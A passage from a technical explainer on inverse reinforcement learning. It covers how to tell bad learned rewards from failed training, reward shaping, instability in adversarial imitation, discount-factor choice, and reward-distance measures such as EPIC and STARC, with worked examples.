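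If A is ruined, the learner that always takes A earns nothing, yet the learned reward ranks it above the courier. The reward is at fault, and better training can't help because A already has the highest learned reward. In the last column, the learner that takes C also has a bad reward, but it earns more than the courier because its training failed.

The recordings are enough to detect bad training. Detecting a bad reward also requires someone to judge whether the policy behaves worse than the demonstrator, which takes outside information that IRL lacks. Even then, the test shows only that the reward ranks these two policies wrongly. The best policy under that reward may still be good. In Q\*bert, for example, T-REX's reward predicted true scores poorly but led to a very high-scoring policy.

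The comparison needs some care in practice:

- The demonstrations should be ones that the reward was not trained on, because a neural network can memorise recordings and give them scores that no policy could reach.
- The policy should start from the same states as the demonstrator. Otherwise shaping terms, which depend on the starting state, distort the comparison.
- If training includes a bonus for randomness, a well-trained policy may give up some learned reward to collect the bonus.
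- A learner with a different body or less information may be unable to reach the demonstrator's score however well it trains, as with the star that the program could not collect.

### Correct rewards that are hard to learn from

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still give a learner almost no guidance. Suppose a keypad has four buttons and opens a door after one particular sequence of 20 presses. A reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else is correct. But there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, so a learner that presses buttons at random will almost certainly never get the 1.

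Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that standard IRL can face the same difficulty. In some tasks with A actions and T steps, standard IRL needs on the order of A^T interactions with the environment to guarantee a policy whose return differs from the demonstrator's by at most half the maximum possible return. This holds even when the reward class contains the true reward and the learner can copy the demonstrator.

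Their remedy is to start practice from states that the demonstrator visited. One version trains the last step first, then the step before it, and so on back to the start. At the keypad, the learner would begin with 19 correct presses already made and need to find only one button out of four. The number of interactions for each step grows as T³ × A² instead of A to the power T. Leaving out constants and the required accuracy, that is 128,000 for the keypad instead of 1.1 trillion.

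The drawback is that errors can compound. If the average training error per step is ε, the learner can fall short of the demonstrator by as much as ε × T², because an early mistake may lead to states where it has never practised. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix practice from the demonstrator's states with practice from the ordinary start. On simulated control tasks, this mixed method learned faster than standard IRL.

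Shaping can also make convergence easier or harder. Suppose the keypad's reward includes a shaping term with Φ equal to the number of correct presses so far. Each correct press then earns about 1 immediately, and the learner soon finds the sequence. If Φ is minus that number, each correct press reduces the reward by about 1, and the learner gets the total back only when the door opens. Both terms leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but a learner is far more likely to converge with the first.

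A policy that seems to have learned nothing may be scoring well on a bad reward. For example, GAIL's log D reward favours crashing early. Suppose the reward is −0.69 per second. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes after three seconds scores about −2, while a 100-second demonstration scores −69. The car has beaten the demonstrator on the learned reward while driving far worse, so the designer should change the reward instead of training for longer.

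### Rewards that move during training

In adversarial imitation, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed reward, as Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. The policy learns by comparing what an action earned with an estimate of the state's usual value, and that estimate comes from earlier versions of the reward. If every output of the reward network rises by 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, every state's value rises by 100. Until the estimates catch up, almost every action appears much better than usual, and the learner struggles to tell good actions from bad ones. To counter this, Tucker and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread after each update.

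The reward and the policy can keep oscillating even when every estimate is exact. Suppose that a learner drives 10 km/h slower than the demonstrator, and the reward has a single weight, on speed, that starts at zero. In each round, the weight rises by 0.1 for every km/h the learner is too slow, and the learner speeds up by 0.1 km/h for every unit of weight. By the time the learner matches the demonstrator, the weight is large, so the learner overshoots. The weight then falls and becomes negative, and the learner slows down too much. After 63 rounds it is about 13.7 km/h too slow, compared with 10 km/h at the start, and the swings keep growing.

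The learner's average speed over those 63 rounds is almost exactly the demonstrator's. This is why Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds. If the latest policy is poor, a designer who keeps only that policy will see a failure that the mixture would have avoided.

Tucker and colleagues provide the best support for the claim about convergence with their experiments on video games. They trained a program on a game's true reward, recorded eight of its runs, and gave these to AIRL, which they had adapted to read images. On Atari games, this basic version never did better than random play. The same reinforcement learning algorithm had learned from the true reward, so the demonstrations were good and the algorithm could solve the task. Brown and colleagues cite the work as showing that leading IRL methods failed on Atari "even with near-optimal demonstrations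 and extensive parameter tuning".

Tucker and colleagues partly blame the reward for the failure. The classifier trained on only 1,024 moments of the learner's play at a time, and it memorised the demonstrations. They checked this on new runs by the same expert, and the classifier attributed more than half of the moments to the learner, when one that could no longer tell the expert from the learner should attribute about half. A reward like this gives the policy little information about how to improve.

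Training the classifier on more of the learner's past play reduced the memorising. On Catcher, a simple game with a paddle and falling blocks, the policies then came close to the expert's performance. On the racing game Enduro, they learned to accelerate and steer but not to avoid other cars, and scored far below the expert's 400 points. Feeding the classifier compressed images reduced memorising on Enduro more than extra data did, but extra data improved the score more, so memorising was only part of the problem. The failure was evidence of a poor reward but not of a poor demonstrator.

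Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, still describe unstable training as a common result of alternating between reward and policy updates. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the instability to the local rewards and shortened inner loops of adversarial methods.

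Their method, TRIRL, keeps the reward from running ahead of the policy. A classifier first estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair than the learner does, and the program moves the reward by a step of size ε towards the logarithm of that ratio. The policy then trains on the new reward, but only within a trust region, which is a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy. Finally, the program goes back and reduces the reward step to

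ε / (1 + η),

where η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. If ε is 0.2 and η is 3, the reward moves by only 0.05. Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy is then the best one for the reduced reward, with the usual bonus for randomness, even though it trained only locally. In theory, each round also brings the learner's behaviour closer to the demonstrator's. Neural networks satisfy this only approximately.

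Diwan and colleagues also froze the final rewards and trained new policies on them from new random starting points. The table compares the returns for TRIRL and AIRL, scaled so that the demonstrator's return is 1.

| Task | TRIRL, during IRL | TRIRL, new policy | AIRL, during IRL | AIRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
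| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The same reinforcement learning algorithm trained all the new policies, so the gap between the two "new policy" columns is evidence about the rewards. If one learned reward trains policies reliably and another doesn't under identical conditions, it is reasonable to suspect the second reward. But only some of the runs with AIRL's rewards reached any meaningful performance, so a designer who made a single run could have judged the same reward good or bad, depending on the random starting point.

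TRIRL can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Diwan and colleagues say it might not converge with a very loose trust region and might take prohibitively long with a very tight one. All the simulated demonstrators in these tests were well trained. A more stable method would match a poor demonstrator's behaviour more reliably.

### When a fully trained policy is worse

Reinforcement learning can also converge completely and give a worse result. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the discount factor that IRL uses both to learn the reward and to train the policy. A lower discount factor speeds up the inner loop and makes the policy more short-sighted, yet it often improves the policy when demonstrations are scarce.

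Xu and colleagues' explanation is overfitting. With a high discount factor, many different policies are optimal for some reward, so a program with little data can easily find a reward that fits the recorded actions and leads to wrong actions elsewhere. With a lower one, fewer policies are possible and the data constrain the choice more tightly. For rewards between 0 and 1, a true discount factor γ₀ and a lower one γ̂ used in learning, they bound the learner's shortfall from an optimal demonstrator by

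(2 / (1 − γ̂)²) × √(ln(S × P / 2δ) / 2N) + (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

Here S is the number of states, P the number of policies that can be optimal under γ̂, N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs and δ the allowed probability of failure. The left term is the error from limited data and grows with γ̂. The right term is the loss from short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

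The formula shows the trade-off but is far too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. With 100 states, four actions, a γ₀ of 0.99 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound at the true discount factor doesn't fall below 100, the largest possible return, until there are at least 2.4 million demonstrated pairs. Lowering γ̂ to 0.9 makes the right-hand term alone 90.

The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues ran two classic IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid world, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. For every amount of data, a discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors. At 0.99, the horizon was correct and the planner could solve such small worlds, but the learned rewards were worse.

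This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin a learned reward. Their result concerns a program that assumes a different discount factor from the demonstrator's, and it considers the worst reward that fits unlimited data. Xu and colleagues have little data, and they train the policy with the same shortened horizon they used to learn the reward, so the shaping terms still cancel.

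Xu and colleagues also give a practical way to choose the horizon. They hold back 20% of the demonstrated pairs, learn a reward from the rest at each of 20 discount factors, and keep the discount factor whose policy best predicts the held-back actions. In their tests, this came very close to the best choice. But the method selects for agreement with the demonstrator, so with a poor demonstrator it would favour the horizon that best predicts the demonstrator's mistakes.

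### Measuring the reward directly

If training a policy is an unreliable test of a reward, it would help to examine the reward itself. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object to the usual practice of judging a reward by training a policy and watching it, because a correct reward looks bad when reinforcement learning fails to optimise it, and a wrong reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The learner goes to A and appears to be perfect, but when A is closed it goes to C, the user's last choice.

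Their alternative, EPIC, is a distance between two rewards that requires no training. The program first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from a broad distribution. Any shaping term adds the same amounts to the different parts of this expression, with opposite signs, so it cancels. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

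The courier's task has one step, so the distance between the learned and true rewards depends only on their correlation. With the three routes weighted equally, that distance is 0.03 if the routes are truly worth 10, 5 and 0, and 0.88 if they are worth 0, 10 and 5. Computing it requires knowing what the routes are worth, but not training a policy to convergence.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm. If a learner optimises reward B instead of the true reward A, it loses at most

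16 × K × ‖A‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖A‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how well the random transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. For 100 states and four actions, K can be as large as 40,000 with uniform coverage. For a reward of size 1, the bound then falls below 1/(1 − γ) only if the distance is under about 0.0000016. In their experiments the distance still predicted how well policies trained on the reward would do, so EPIC is more useful than its worst-case guarantee suggests.

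EPIC samples transitions that may be impossible, such as a car jumping from one city to another, and a learned reward can have arbitrary values for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such transitions fall outside the reward's training data, and proposes a distance called DARD that uses the environment's own transitions.

EPIC can also count two rewards as different when no policy could tell them apart. Suppose that crossing a junction leads to a green light or a red one with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases and a reward of 2 for green and 0 for red have the same average, so they rank all policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove this difference as well as shaping, then rescale both rewards and measure how far apart they are. One way to do this is to replace each reward with

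average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy. The result measures how much better or worse an action is than what that policy would normally earn.

EPIC's bound covers only the optimal policies of the two rewards. STARC's guarantee is closer to what a comparison with the demonstrator requires, because it covers every pair of policies, including the demonstrator's and a half-trained learner's. If the learner scores at least as well as the demonstrator on the learned reward, a small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much worse the learner can be on the true reward. The score test can therefore use this distance instead of a person's judgement of the behaviour.

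Skalse and colleagues also prove a converse, that a large distance means the learned reward ranks some pair of policies badly wrong, although a particular learner may never encounter that pair. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can guarantee this in every environment, since the reward doesn't matter where actions have no effect. STARC avoids the problem by measuring distance for one particular environment. Computing it therefore requires knowing where actions lead, and a small distance on one motorway is weak evidence about another.

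All these distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods learn and trusting the largest group that agrees. This could reveal a network that trained badly, but not a demonstrator's systematic error, because any method that assumes the courier usually chooses well will rank route A highest.

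### Bounding the loss without the true reward

Another kind of check replaces the unknown true reward with many possible ones. Bayesian IRL gives each reward in a class a probability, which is higher when the reward explains the demonstrations better. In 2018, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum used this to estimate how bad a given policy might be. They draw many rewards according to these probabilities, calculate how far the policy falls short of the best policy under each, and report a high percentile of the shortfalls, with an allowance for the limited number of draws.

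The same calculation works with the demonstrator in place of the best policy. Suppose a program draws 1,000 sets of weights for the novice's two driving features, and under 950 of them the learner's return is at most 0.5 below the novice's. Before the allowance for sampling, the bound on the loss is 0.5 at the 95% level. The program needs only the feature totals of the policy and the demonstrator, so the policy can come from any source, including a training run that never converged.

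The probabilities depend on the assumed model of the demonstrator, however. Over a year, the courier takes route A on about 182 days, B on 110 and C on 73. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality and starts with no preference among the routes calculates a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that B is better than A. It would therefore conclude that a learner who always takes A almost certainly does no worse than the courier. If roadworks have ruined A, this conclusion is wrong, and another year of similar records would increase the probability the program assigns to it.
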